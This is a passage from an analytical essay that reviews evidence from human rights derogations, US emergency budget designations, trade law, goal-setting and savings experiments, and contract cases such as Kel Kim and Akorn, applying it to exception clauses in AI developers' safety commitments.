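Misuse is easier to identify under human rights treaties, because they let a state suspend only some rights. To use the exception, a state "derogates" by formally notifying the other parties that it is suspending certain rights. Police may then be allowed to hold suspects longer without a hearing, but torture is still banned, so it can be identified as misuse without judging how serious the emergency was.

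Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, applied this distinction to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on such rights. He tested whether violations rose while derogations were in force between 1981 and 2008. Autocracies violated both kinds of right more, and governments between autocracy and democracy increased violations of some rights of each kind. He found no statistically significant increase in either kind in democracies. The treaty's absolute bans therefore seem to fail in the countries where people most need them.

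Neumayer's results are still subject to a selection problem. Governments derogate during insurgencies and riots, when their police might torture more people anyway, and autocracies may derogate in worse conflicts than democracies do. So the results show that the exception failed to contain violations in autocracies, but not that it caused them.

Governments also choose whether to give notice at all. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, studied derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007 to find out why a government would. They argue that a derogation gives a government time and "legal breathing space" from voters, courts and interest groups by signalling that the suspension of rights is lawful and temporary. A government with little to fear from voters or judges gains less from this signal, which fits their finding that democracies are the most likely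 to derogate.

If they are right, the governments that file notices include many that intend to stay within the rules, and the worst offenders may never appear in the data. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during COVID-19, gives this some support. It found that states which took emergency measures without derogating were more likely to discriminate, to violate rights that no state may suspend, and to set no time limit. The derogating states were not the usual strong democracies, so the difference is harder to attribute to regime type alone. Still, the study cannot show that filing a notice made any government behave better. The International Law Association also describes states taking emergency measures in a growing range of situations, whether or not they declare an emergency or notify the international bodies.

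This gives drafters of exceptions a reason to worry about whether governments will want to use the official route. A government that files a notice draws its critics' attention to what it is doing. If filing brings only criticism, while quietly ignoring the treaty brings none, the notice requirement will mainly penalize honest governments.

### "Emergency" spending in the United States budget

American budget law allows a more direct test, because anyone can compare how spending was labeled with what it paid for. In 1990 Congress set annual caps on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that it votes on each year. The caps did not apply to items that Congress and the president both designated as emergencies. The law attached no penalty to the designation and did not define an emergency. In 1991 the White House budget office proposed that emergency spending should be necessary, sudden,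 urgent, unforeseen and not permanent, but these criteria did not bind Congress.

The best-known misuse concerns the 2000 census. The Constitution requires a census every ten years, so the need for one was foreseeable, but Congress designated the year's entire census budget of about $4.5 billion as emergency spending. Only about $1.7 billion of that was arguably unforeseen. It covered the fuller count needed after the Supreme Court ruled in January 1999 that the government could not use statistical sampling to divide House seats among the states.

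Later examples are larger. The original caps expired in 2002, and when new ones took effect in the following decade, a separate exemption for war spending worked in the same way. In its 2020 budget request, the Trump administration classified about $98 billion of the Pentagon's ordinary costs as war spending, while openly describing them as base requirements. Congress raised the caps instead. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress designated as emergency spending more than $400 billion over five years for bridges, railways, broadband and other projects. Much of this work was necessary and some was urgent, but a five-year construction programme is not a response to a sudden need.

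Emergency-designated spending since 1991 totals trillions of dollars, the largest part of it for pandemic relief in 2020. Few people would deny that the pandemic was an emergency, so the total is a poor measure of misuse. Sorting the items by the five tests of 1991 would give a much better one, although people would still disagree a lot about what was "necessary" or "urgent".

In March 2025 President Trump declined to accept Congress's emergency designation for about $2.9 billion of spending, which blocked the money because it was available only if he agreed. He may have been trying to reserve the designation for real emergencies or to stop programmes he disliked, but the decision alone does not show which.

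The census case largely avoids the selection problem, because no crisis was driving both the designation and the outcome. But without the exemption, Congress might have cut other programmes, as the caps were meant to make it do, or it might have raised the caps, as it did several times between 2013 and 2019. If it would have raised the caps, the exemption affected how Congress exceeded its limit more than whether it did.

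### What the sceptic and the defender can claim

A sceptic can fairly claim that exceptions are misused, even in democracies. A democratic legislature openly classed the census as an emergency, with the president's agreement, although censuses had been scheduled for two centuries. The sceptic can add that broad emergency powers have no demonstrated benefit in natural disasters, and that formal limits do little where nobody can enforce them. But the evidence does not support the claim that emergency clauses cause democracies to fail. Lührmann and Rooney's results are compatible with either a large or a small effect.

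Bjørnskov and colleagues classed only about one emergency in seven as unlawful, and Neumayer found no significant rise in violations when democracies derogated. Defenders of emergency clauses can cite these findings, but they don't show that the clauses restrain governments. Democracies have elections, courts and a free press, which may explain their better record whether or not the clauses have any effect. The best argument for the clauses is still that a government without a usable one may act outside any limits.

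The sceptic is more convincing about clauses that can be invoked without consequences and that only the user interprets. Neither side has shown what happens when a clause has a narrow trigger, a consequence for using it and a requirement for independent proof, because the studies compare existing constitutions and treaties, and few of those combine all three. An AI developer that judges its own exceptions is more like the governments that no court could correct than the democracies in Neumayer's sample. Its customers and employees could leave if it misused an exception, but only if they found out.

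## Do exceptions lead people to accept and keep stricter commitments?

An exception that people sometimes misuse may still be worth having if it persuades them to promise more. Defenders of exceptions claim that parties make promises that include them more often, promise more and keep their word for longer. Rosendorff and Milner's model gives reasons to expect this between governments. The evidence, from tariffs, step counts and savings accounts, is mixed.

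### Antidumping laws and tariff ceilings

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether exceptions lead countries to accept and keep stricter trade commitments. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow antidumping duties, but a country can use this exception only if it has an antidumping law and officials to run the investigations. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore counted a country as having the exception only if it had a working antidumping system. This was a sensible measure because governments use antidumping more than any other trade exception.

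Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining the WTO leads some countries to pass antidumping laws, so simply comparing countries with and without these laws would be misleading. They therefore modelled the two decisions together. After this correction, countries with a working antidumping system were significantly more likely to join. They also accepted lower ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. These results support the first two parts of the defenders' claim.

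The result on ceilings is less impressive than it looks, because a WTO member can already raise its tariffs up to the ceiling whenever it likes. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* counts this as one of the WTO's two important flexibility mechanisms. Suppose a country that charges 5 per cent passes an antidumping law and lowers its ceiling from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. It has promised more on paper, but it may be almost as free to protect an industry as before. Governments do seem to swap one kind of flexibility for the other. Among 129 WTO members between 1996 and 2011, those with less room below their ceilings were less likely to raise tariffs and more likely to use measures such as antidumping duties.

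The result on applied tariffs has a similar weakness. Ordinary tariff figures leave out antidumping duties, so a government can cut its general tariff and use them to restore part of the protection for the industries that complain most. The statistical correction is also hard to get right, because it needs a factor that leads countries to adopt antidumping laws without otherwise affecting their trade policy, and a government that favours open trade may also be more likely to build a competent trade ministry.

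None of the three outcomes measures how long a country keeps its promises under strain. The 2008 financial crisis tested this. So many industries were suffering at once that governments could have wrecked the trading system using only lawful exceptions. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, asked them to hold back, and protection rose less than many economists had feared. Since the exceptions were available, something other than their wording must have restrained governments.

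### Goals with an emergency reserve

Researchers can randomly assign exceptions to people, which they cannot do with countries' antidumping laws. *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence* (Sharif, 2017) describes experiments by Sharif and Suzanne Shu on goals with an "emergency reserve", a small, fixed number of lapses that a person may use if necessary.

In one experiment, 226 people at an American university could earn a dollar each day for a week by typing out 35 CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. They received another five dollars if they met their goal, which was either five days, seven days, or seven days with up to two excused "in case you need it". The groups with the five-day goal and the excused days faced identical payments, because both earned the bonus after five days of work. Yet 52.5 per cent of those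 with excused days worked at least five days, compared with 25.9 per cent of those with the five-day goal.

*Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2021) describes a longer test with 273 students and staff. Participants walked normally for a week, then tried for four weeks to meet a daily step goal 20 per cent above their own average. The table compares the two experiments. The skips in the step experiment expired at the end of each week, though another group that could save them up did almost as well.

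| Goal | Typing: worked at least five days | Steps: days per week on target | Steps: on target the day after the week's first miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, no exceptions | 32% | 2.8 | 38% |
| Five days | 26% | 3.1 | 42% |
| Seven days, with two emergency skips | 53% | 4.0 | 60% |

The last column is relevant to whether an exception helps a commitment survive a lapse, but the people who missed a day in one group may have differed from those who missed a day in another. Sharif and Shu addressed this problem in a laboratory study of 1,206 people who played a series of word puzzles, randomly assigning each person a second puzzle that was either very easy or nearly impossible. Failure made people with a strict goal give up sooner. Those who failed the second puzzle tried an average of 1.50 more, compared with 2.03 for those who solved it. Failure made almost no difference to people with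 one emergency point in reserve, who tried an average of 2.02 more puzzles after failing and 2.04 after succeeding.

The step experiment is the best evidence that an exception can make a promise last longer, but the stakes were tiny, since nobody lost money by giving up. Even the most successful group averaged only four days a week, when the goal required five after both skips. The exception brought people closer to a demanding goal, but most of them probably still missed it.

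Sharif and Shu think that the reserve works because people are reluctant to use it. To test this, they asked 601 people to find differences between two pictures and gave some of them a spare point. People whose spare point was labeled "emergency" found 6.98 differences before giving up, compared with 6.34 for people whose point was labeled "bonus". The gap could be chance (*p* = 0.076), but it fits the theory that using an exception should have some drawback, even if it is only slight guilt.

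But people don't necessarily choose the version that works best. When Sharif asked the participants which goal they would want next time, 31 per cent chose the one with the bonus point and 14 per cent the one with the emergency point. In another study, people chose between a goal of three points with an emergency point and a goal of three where "it's okay" to score two. Two thirds preferred the "it's okay" goal, but people given that goal in a later experiment gave up sooner. A developer that writes its own safety promise faces the same choice and has good reason to pick the more comfortable wording.

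The evidence on whether exceptions make people more willing to sign up is more favourable, but it consists largely of hypothetical choices. Sharif asked 100 people to choose between diet plans that set a daily limit in points. Of these, 46 per cent chose a limit of 30 with two emergency points a day, 29 per cent chose a flat limit of 32, and 25 per cent chose a flat limit of 30. In a separate sample, 55 per cent chose the plan with emergency points when it offered 14 a week instead of two a day.

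### Savers who wanted no way out

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019) found a different pattern when they used real money. In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, they ran two experiments with 1,045 American adults. Each person received $50, $100 or $500 and divided it between an ordinary account and one that restricted withdrawals until a date the saver chose, up to a year away. In one part of the study, both accounts paid 22 per cent interest, so the restricted account offered no financial advantage.

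Savers put 39 per cent of their money into the restricted account when it charged a 10 per cent penalty on early withdrawals, and 45 per cent when the penalty was 20 per cent. They put in 56 per cent when the account allowed no early withdrawals. The first two figures did not differ significantly, but the third was clearly higher than either. Other participants, who could choose between two restricted accounts, put twice as much into the one with no early withdrawals as into the one with a 10 per cent penalty.

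A saver who expects to be tempted has a good reason to behave like this. If the penalty is too low to stop him, he will take the money out anyway and lose part of it. A complete ban prevents both the withdrawal and the loss. But when the restricted account paid 23 per cent interest, it attracted about 60 per cent of the money whatever the penalty. Beshears and colleagues infer that the extra interest drew in people who saw no need for restraint, and that these people deposited less as the terms became stricter, offsetting the larger deposits of those who wanted restraint.

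The result suggests that people do not always need an exception before they will commit. Savers could still keep whatever they might need in the ordinary account, so it does not show that they wanted to do without flexibility. On average, they locked up a little over half of the money completely and left the rest free. An AI developer could do something similar by making an unconditional promise about its most dangerous capabilities and a looser one about everything else.

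People also misjudge how large a penalty they need. Beshears and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Anett John in which savers set their own penalties for abandoning a savings plan, and more than half ended up paying them. Americans also withdraw a lot of their retirement savings early, despite a 10 per cent penalty. For every dollar that households under 55 contributed in 2010, they withdrew 20 cents early with a penalty and another 21 cents under the exceptions that waive it.

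In *Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2025) calculate what penalty a government should set for withdrawing retirement savings early. Suppose that a saver, when tempted, values a dollar in retirement at only 70 cents. A 30 per cent penalty leaves him 70 cents if he withdraws that dollar today, which cancels out his impatience, so he withdraws only for a reason he would have accepted in advance. If all savers are equally impatient, one account with this penalty is close to the best arrangement. If they differ, any single penalty that restrains the impatient is needlessly harsh on the patient. It is then better to give savers two accounts, one that allows withdrawals at any time without penalty and one that allows none until retirement. A fixed price for using an exception in an industry-wide safety promise would have the same problem, since a sum that restrains a small developer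 may not deter a rich one.

Savers with less to spare reacted differently to strict terms. In *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, Dupas and Robinson (2013) worked with savings clubs in Kenya. Some members received a lockable metal box for health savings and kept the key themselves. Others received the same kind of box, but an outsider held the key until they had saved enough for their chosen health product. Having a safe place to keep money was enough to raise health savings by 66 per cent. Tying the money to a purpose helped only when the purpose was emergencies, or when friends and relatives often asked the saver for money. In an earlier version of the paper, Dupas and Robinson reported that reserving money for preventive care reduced savings on average, because people could not afford to tie it up.

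Much of the difference is probably because the American participants were dividing money they had just received as a gift, while the Kenyans were setting aside money they might need the following week. A strict promise is attractive when the main danger is temptation, but risky when real emergencies are frequent. The emergency savings in Kenya also show that a limited exception can succeed where a complete lock fails. The Wilson Quarterly reports that nearly half of the participants were still using the boxes or the other savings schemes two years after the study ended.

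### Rewarding people who leave openly

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) uses a computer model to compare a strict promise with a flexible one. Two players first decide whether to commit to cooperating, which would take a small amount from each player's payoff. They then cooperate, defect or leave. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If either leaves, both receive a fixed sum between 0 and 1. In a population of 100, players tend to copy the strategies of others who have done better.

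When players get no reward for keeping a promise, the option to leave makes them slightly more willing to commit. But once commitment costs anything, hardly anyone cooperates, because players promise and then leave.

Song and Han next add a reward. The strict rule pays it only to committed players who cooperate. The flexible rule also pays committed players who leave, as long as they don't defect. Suppose that the reward is 0.5 and that leaving is worth 0.6. Under the strict rule, a committed player gets 1.5 by cooperating with a cooperator, loses 0.5 by cooperating with a defector, and gets 0.6 by leaving. If the partner will either cooperate or defect, cooperating is better than leaving when the chance of cooperation is above 55 per cent. Under the flexible rule, leaving is worth 1.1, so the chance has to be above 80 per cent. (The cost of commitment is the same in every case and does not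 affect the comparison.)

In the model, the strict rule produces more cooperation. The flexible rule can produce higher welfare (the players' total payoff) when leaving brings a high payoff and the reward is no more than about 0.5, because players then gain more from taking a good alternative than from attempting cooperation that often fails. If commitment itself reduces players' payoffs by more, the strict rule again produces higher welfare in most cases.

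The flexible rule poorly represents the exceptions that Rosendorff and Milner defend, because it pays players to use the exception instead of charging them and requires no evidence that anything has gone wrong. The model shows that free exits undermine cooperation, which defenders of exceptions that carry a charge already believe. Its welfare result also depends on leaving doing little harm, since the abandoned partner receives the same sum as the player who left and nobody else is affected.

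### Who pays for a lapse

The studies disagree partly because using the exception was less appealing in some than in others. Sharif and Shu's participants were reluctant to use a skip labelled for emergencies, and they did better than people with a strict goal. In Song and Han's model, players earned a reward for leaving and did worse at cooperating. The results also depend on whether people expect to misuse the exception. Savers who distrusted themselves put more money where they couldn't reach it. They were protecting their own money, so they had no reason to hide their doubts.

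A company that promises other people safety is in a different position. It may want a loose exception because it expects to be tempted to break the promise, or because it honestly fears an attack on hospitals that only its untested model could stop. Outsiders see the same clause in both cases, so developers' preference for promises with exceptions is weak evidence that those exceptions benefit anyone else.

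Lapses also harm different people in each case. A saver who raids her account is poorer in old age, and a walker who skips a day is less fit, but both can weigh that loss against what they gain. A tariff increase hurts foreign exporters, but their governments helped write the rules and can respond. If an AI developer skips its tests and the model helps someone build a weapon, the victims had no say in the exception and cannot retaliate. Savings experiments can therefore help predict whether a developer will make a promise and return to it after a lapse, but they cannot show how many lapses the public should accept in exchange.

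Suppose that ten developers each release ten models, one of which is dangerous. Four accept a strict promise to test every model, so they test 40 models, including four dangerous ones. Eight would accept a promise with an exception, and each would use the exception for two models, so they would test 64. If they chose those two models at random, they would test about six of the dangerous models, and the looser promise would be safer. But a developer's dangerous model may also be its most capable and the most profitable to release early. If each developer used an exception on that model, all eight dangerous models would go untested. The looser promise protects the public better only if developers use the exception for fewer than half of the dangerous models, which can't be determined from the number of developers that sign or the number of models they test.

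## Can an outsider check that the trigger has been met?

A developer that had to prove an emergency each time would find it harder to save its exceptions for its most profitable models. Halac and Yared assume that the rule-maker learns the truth by paying a fee. Real judges have to work it out from documents and witnesses, often long after the event. Contract law has the longest record of judges trying to do this, because tenants, suppliers and shipowners have always asked courts to excuse them from promises that had become hard to keep.

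### What a force majeure clause requires

Suppose the AI developer has also promised a group of hospitals that it will deliver a tested model by 1 June, and the testing laboratory burns down in May. The contract has a force majeure clause. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Force Majeure and Common Law Defenses* (2020), a survey of American state law, compares force majeure to an affirmative defence, the kind that a defendant has to prove. The developer would typically have to show five things:

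1. The clause covers the event. "Fire" in the list would settle this.
2. The event was outside the developer's control. In a New York appeal reported by Leagle, the clause listed "plant shutdown", but the court still refused to excuse the company, because such clauses protect only against circumstances beyond the parties' control. Otherwise a company could excuse itself by closing its own plant.
3. The event caused the failure. If the model would not have been ready before August anyway, the fire may be no excuse. In *Classic Maritime v Limbungan* (2019), the English Court of Appeal held a charterer liable for failing to ship iron ore after a dam burst at the mine, because it would not have shipped the ore even if the dam had held.
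4. The developer gave notice promptly, so that the hospitals could make other plans. Under some contracts a party that gives notice late loses the excuse.
5. The developer made reasonable efforts to overcome the problem, for instance by looking for another laboratory.

A judge can check most of this against a fire report, a dated email and the developer's schedule. But the fire would excuse only the late delivery, not the release of an untested model, because the developer can always keep its promise not to release by waiting. Force majeure therefore suits promises to do something but is little help with promises not to do something. An attack on hospitals doesn't stop the developer from waiting either, so an exception for attacks needs its own trigger.

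If the contract had no such clause, the developer would depend on the law's default rules. English law long held people to their promises whatever happened. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down days before a series of concerts, and the promoters who had hired it sued the owners for their wasted preparation costs. The court excused both sides because they had assumed, when they made the contract, that the hall would still exist. This became the doctrine of impossibility. The related doctrine of frustration of purpose covers performance that is possible but pointless. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII, and the king fell ill. The rooms were still available, but the court excused him from paying the balance of the rent.

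These doctrines are narrower than a well-drafted clause. In New York, impossibility excuses a party only if an event destroys the subject matter or the means of performance, and only if nobody could have foreseen that event or guarded against it in the contract. A judge might well say that the developer could have foreseen a fire. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* reports that these defenses rarely get past the opening stage of a New York lawsuit. A clause can cover events the parties foresaw and can suspend a duty for a few weeks, whereas the doctrines usually end the contract.

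### Lists and catch-all phrases

In the leading New York case on listed events, Kel Kim, the tenant of a roller skating rink, had promised its landlord to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. Its insurer declined to renew the policy in 1986, during a crisis in the insurance industry, and Kel Kim said that no company would insure any rink for more than $500,000. The lease excused delays caused by labour disputes, riots, war, bad weather and several other listed events, as well as by "other similar causes beyond the control of such party".

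In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals ruled for the landlord against a tenant, Kel Kim, that had lost the insurance its lease required and relied on a force majeure clause. The court held that such a clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event, and that a catch-all phrase covers only events of the same kind as those listed. The listed events interrupted daily business at the premises, whereas the insurance protected the landlord against claims, so the catch-all phrase did not cover its loss. Kel Kim had obtained full cover again by August 1987 but still lost the lease.

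Two judges in the court below, the New York Appellate Division, had dissented in *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* They read the same words broadly, but would have excused Kel Kim only from buying the insurance it could not get, and only for as long as it could not get it. This would have limited the landlord's loss without requiring the drafters to have predicted an insurance crisis. But a landlord who had bargained for $1 million of cover would have had half of it while the skating rink stayed open.

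Many businesses relied on similar catch-all phrases during the pandemic, mostly without success, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Signals Broader Interpretation of Catchall Provisions* (2022). The auction house Phillips did succeed. It had guaranteed the art dealer JN at least $5 million for a painting by Rudolf Stingel, which it was to sell in New York in May 2020. Phillips could terminate the agreement if it postponed the auction for "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control", including, "without limitation", natural disasters, wars and terrorist attacks. It postponed the auction in March, terminated the agreement on 1 June and held a remote auction on 2 July without the painting.

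In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), JN argued that a pandemic is not a natural disaster, and that it should be allowed to investigate whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court applying New York law, avoided that question. It held that the pandemic and the governor's shutdown orders were circumstances beyond the parties' reasonable control, and that they resembled the listed examples, all of which cause large-scale disruption to society through no fault of the parties.

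The case shows that a general phrase can be easier to test than a specific one. Nobody needed to know where the virus came from to see that Phillips could not lawfully hold the auction. But courts may not agree on how broadly to apply such phrases. *2nd Circ. Reasoning In COVID Force Majeure Case Is Flawed* (Wurtzel, 2022) disputes the decision, and the Second Circuit accepted *Kel Kim* as binding.

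JN also claimed that Phillips had used the pandemic as a pretext to get out of the $5 million guarantee. The court held that Phillips could terminate for any motive if the trigger was present. A judge can verify a shutdown order much more easily than a motive, but ignoring motive means that contract law gives little protection against a party that exploits a real emergency, as Trujillo exploited the hurricane.

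### Reasonable efforts

The requirement of reasonable efforts could help with this, since it denies the excuse to a party that could have coped, but a judge then has to decide how much effort to expect. In one dispute, MUR, a shipowner, had agreed to ship bauxite every month from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which would pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made dollar payments likely to be late. MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert on receipt, and to cover any resulting loss, but MUR refused.

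The arbitrators found that MUR should have accepted the offer because it would have achieved the same result at no cost to MUR, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024). It held that reasonable efforts means efforts to perform the contract as written, and this contract required payment in dollars. Unless the contract clearly provides otherwise, a party does not have to accept a substitute.

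One of the court's reasons was certainty. If MUR had to accept an equivalent substitute, every dispute would raise questions about whether the substitute was equivalent and whether it did any hidden harm. The court chose a test that outsiders can apply by reading the contract, but this meant that MUR could stop its ships over a problem that RTI had offered to solve at its own expense. Similarly, the developer in the laboratory example could refuse the hospitals' offer to accept tests from a laboratory that the contract didn't name, unless the contract required it to accept such substitutes.

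### Proving that a change is big enough

Some triggers depend on how large an effect is. A company that agrees to buy another usually has to wait months to complete the purchase, so the agreement lets it withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect" in the meantime. Lawyers define this phrase at length but seldom give a number. In the agreement between the German healthcare company Fresenius and the American drug maker Akorn, worth $4.75 billion according to Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds "Material Adverse Effect" Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018), a material adverse effect was essentially anything that had "a material adverse effect" on Akorn's business, results or finances.

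Most of the definition dealt with causes. Fresenius accepted the risk of recessions, wars, pandemics and anything else that hit the whole industry, while Akorn kept the risks of its own business. If an industry-wide event hurt Akorn disproportionately, only the extra harm counted. A judge could test this by comparing Akorn's results with those of other drug makers.

After the signing in April 2017, Akorn's profits collapsed, and anonymous letters alleged that it had violated regulatory requirements when developing its products. Fresenius terminated a year later, and Akorn sued. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (2018), the judge put the burden of proof on Fresenius. It had to show that the damage would last for a period "measured in years rather than months". The opinion compared Akorn with companies in earlier cases, where the buyers had failed.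 (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.)

| Target company | Fall in results | Material adverse effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Huntsman (2008) | EBITDA down 3% in a year, with a further fall of 7% to 11% forecast | No |
| IBP (2001) | Earnings down 64% in one quarter, followed by a recovery | No, but the judge was "torn" |
| Akorn (2018) | EBITDA down 86% in a year, with no recovery in sight | Yes |

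No single percentage separates these cases. A fixed threshold of 50 per cent in any quarter would have let IBP's buyer escape because of a harsh winter and the ordinary cycle of the meat trade. The open standard avoided that mistake but made the outcome so hard to predict that many deal lawyers had come to believe no court would ever find a material adverse effect (Slack and Glasser, 2018, *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018) two months later.

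Fresenius won partly because the agreement gave it reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records. Its investigators found pervasive problems with the reliability of Akorn's data. The trial took five days, with sixteen live witnesses and 1,892 exhibits. Akorn argued that Fresenius simply regretted the deal, and the judge found some evidence of that. He still ruled for Fresenius because Akorn's decline was real and specific to the company.

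A party can also lose an argument about an emergency that everyone agrees was real. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels*, a buyer that withdrew from a $5.8 billion purchase of fifteen hotels in 2020 could not rely on the pandemic as a material adverse effect. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues Precedential Decision Addressing the Impact of COVID-19* (2020) explains that the contract's definition excluded "natural disasters or calamities", and the court held that this covered a pandemic even though the word "pandemic" did not appear. The law firm Morris James reports that the court consulted a dictionary, a much more generous approach than the judges took in *Kel Kim*.

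But the seller had also promised to run the hotels as it always had unless the buyer agreed to a change. Without asking, it closed two hotels, ran the other thirteen at a minimal level, and laid off or furloughed the equivalent of more than 5,200 full-time employees. Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Decides Important Contract Interpretation Dispute* (2021) reports that the state's highest court confirmed that this breached the contract. The seller lost the sale because it had not asked for consent, a procedural step that any outsider could check. The buyer could not have unreasonably refused, so a request might have saved the sale.

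### Germany's emergency borrowing

Governments face similar tests in public law, but courts often hesitate to second-guess their judgment. Germany's constitutional debt brake limits the federal government's structural borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Parliament first used the exception for unusual emergencies in March 2020, because of the pandemic. For 2021 it authorised about €240 billion of borrowing, including €60 billion that turned out not to be needed.

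In early 2022 a new coalition amended the 2021 budget retroactively and moved the unused €60 billion of borrowing authority to a fund for energy and climate projects, to spend in later years. The debt would count towards 2021, when the limit was suspended. Opposition members of parliament challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court, in *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), struck it down for three reasons, each sufficient on its own:

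- Parliament had not adequately shown a connection between the pandemic and the projects. The government argued that public investment would help the economy recover, but the fund's programmes were older than the pandemic, and nobody had explained what earlier transfers to the fund had achieved or why the €60 billion had gone unused.
- The money was for later years, while an emergency declaration covers only the year for which parliament makes it.
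- Parliament passed the amendment after the budget year had ended.

In its *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court did not dispute that the pandemic was an emergency. It required a causal link between the emergency and the borrowing, which the constitution's text does not mention. The court derived this requirement from the purpose of the exception and left parliament a wide margin in judging whether the link exists, but parliament must give reasons that let the court check whether its judgement is plausible. The margin shrinks as time passes and as the effects of the crisis become more indirect. A government that keeps borrowing must explain why the crisis continues, whether its earlier measures worked and why the new ones suit the purpose.

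The court was stricter about dates. It applied full review to the rules on budget years, because a judge can check when parliament passed a law without knowing any economics. If parliament wants emergency money for another year, it must declare an emergency for that year and spend the money within it. The ruling took away €60 billion that the government had planned to spend. Uebelmesser (2023), in *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget*, calls the ruling very strict and writes that it surprised many.

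But the court took nineteen months to rule on the application, which it received in April 2022, and it refused to freeze the money in the meantime. Its ruling made the exception hard to misuse, so politicians openly changed the rule instead. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution, with the required two-thirds majorities, to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake and to allow a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects.

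### When a state claims to be the sole judge

The security exception in the GATT, Article XXI, lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies or comes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The phrase "which it considers" makes the clause at least partly self-judging, meaning that the country invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. The United States has long maintained that the whole clause is self-judging. For decades no panel ruled on this, partly because governments feared the consequences of a ruling.

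The first ruling came in 2019, after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed that no WTO panel could review its reasons. The panel held that a country may judge for itself what is necessary, but that a panel can review whether a war or an emergency in international relations exists, because that is a question of fact. It ruled for Russia because relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test, and the restrictions were not so remote from the emergency as to be an implausible response.

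The panel also expected a fuller explanation from a country whose emergency looks less like war. The German court's sliding scale similarly requires the party invoking the exception to explain more when its need is less obvious.

In a 2020 case, Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. The panel then applied a weak test, which required only a plausible connection between the Saudi measures and security. It allowed the measures that stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but found that the failure to prosecute a pirate channel copying the broadcaster's programmes did not meet even this test.

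In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. WTO panels ruled against it outright in December 2022, finding that excess steel capacity around the world was not an emergency in international relations, which has to be comparable to war in gravity. The American government rejected the rulings and said that it would not let WTO panels decide on its security. It then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect. In 2025 the United States raised most of these tariffs to 50 per cent.

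### Which triggers held

| Exception | Wording of the trigger | Who reviewed it | Result for the party invoking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kel Kim's lease | A list and "similar causes" | Court | Refused |
| Phillips's auction | A general phrase with examples | Court | Accepted |
| Fresenius's purchase | A general standard with excluded causes | Court | Accepted |
| German borrowing | A general standard with fixed dates | Court | Refused |
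| Russian transit limits | Listed situations, with necessity left to the state | WTO panel | Accepted |
| American steel tariffs | The same clause | WTO panel, with no working appeal | Refused, without effect |

Whether a trigger restrained anyone depended more on who made the final decision than on how precisely the trigger was worded. The German court was able to test how parliament had used "unusual emergency", even though the phrase is very vague. The American tariffs failed a test under a more detailed clause but stayed in place. These are all disputed cases, though. Parties seldom go to court when a fire has plainly destroyed a laboratory, so the record probably understates how well simple, listed triggers work.

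A narrow list works badly when something new happens. Suppose the developer's exception covers attacks on hospitals, but criminals shut down water treatment plants. A judge who followed *Kel Kim* would refuse the exception, however many people lacked clean water. The developer would have to withhold a useful model or break its promise without any limits on how it did so. A trigger based on effects, such as an attack that cuts off an essential public service in at least three cities, would cover both cases, and an outsider could check it by counting the cities. It would still miss an attack that affected only two very large cities.

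Contract cases are a poor guide to how fast a trigger must be checked. Even *Akorn*, which the parties litigated quickly, took more than five months from termination to judgment. That delay is acceptable when a court can order one side to pay the other afterwards, but no court can recall a model whose weights are public. If an exception permits an irreversible release, someone would have to check the trigger beforehand, which is a reason to base the trigger on facts that an outsider can confirm within hours.

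The outsider also needs access to the relevant people and records. Fresenius had a contractual right to question Akorn's employees and read its records. Without that right, Fresenius might have had little evidence beyond Akorn's falling profits and two anonymous letters. When a developer publishes a safety promise, nobody gets such a right unless the developer grants it. Confirming that a rival lacks safeguards is even harder, because the rival has not promised anyone access.

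## Do supermajorities and outside approval hold exceptions back?

A court usually rules on an exception long after someone has used it. Drafters who want an earlier check can require another body's approval and make it harder to get the longer the exception lasts.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

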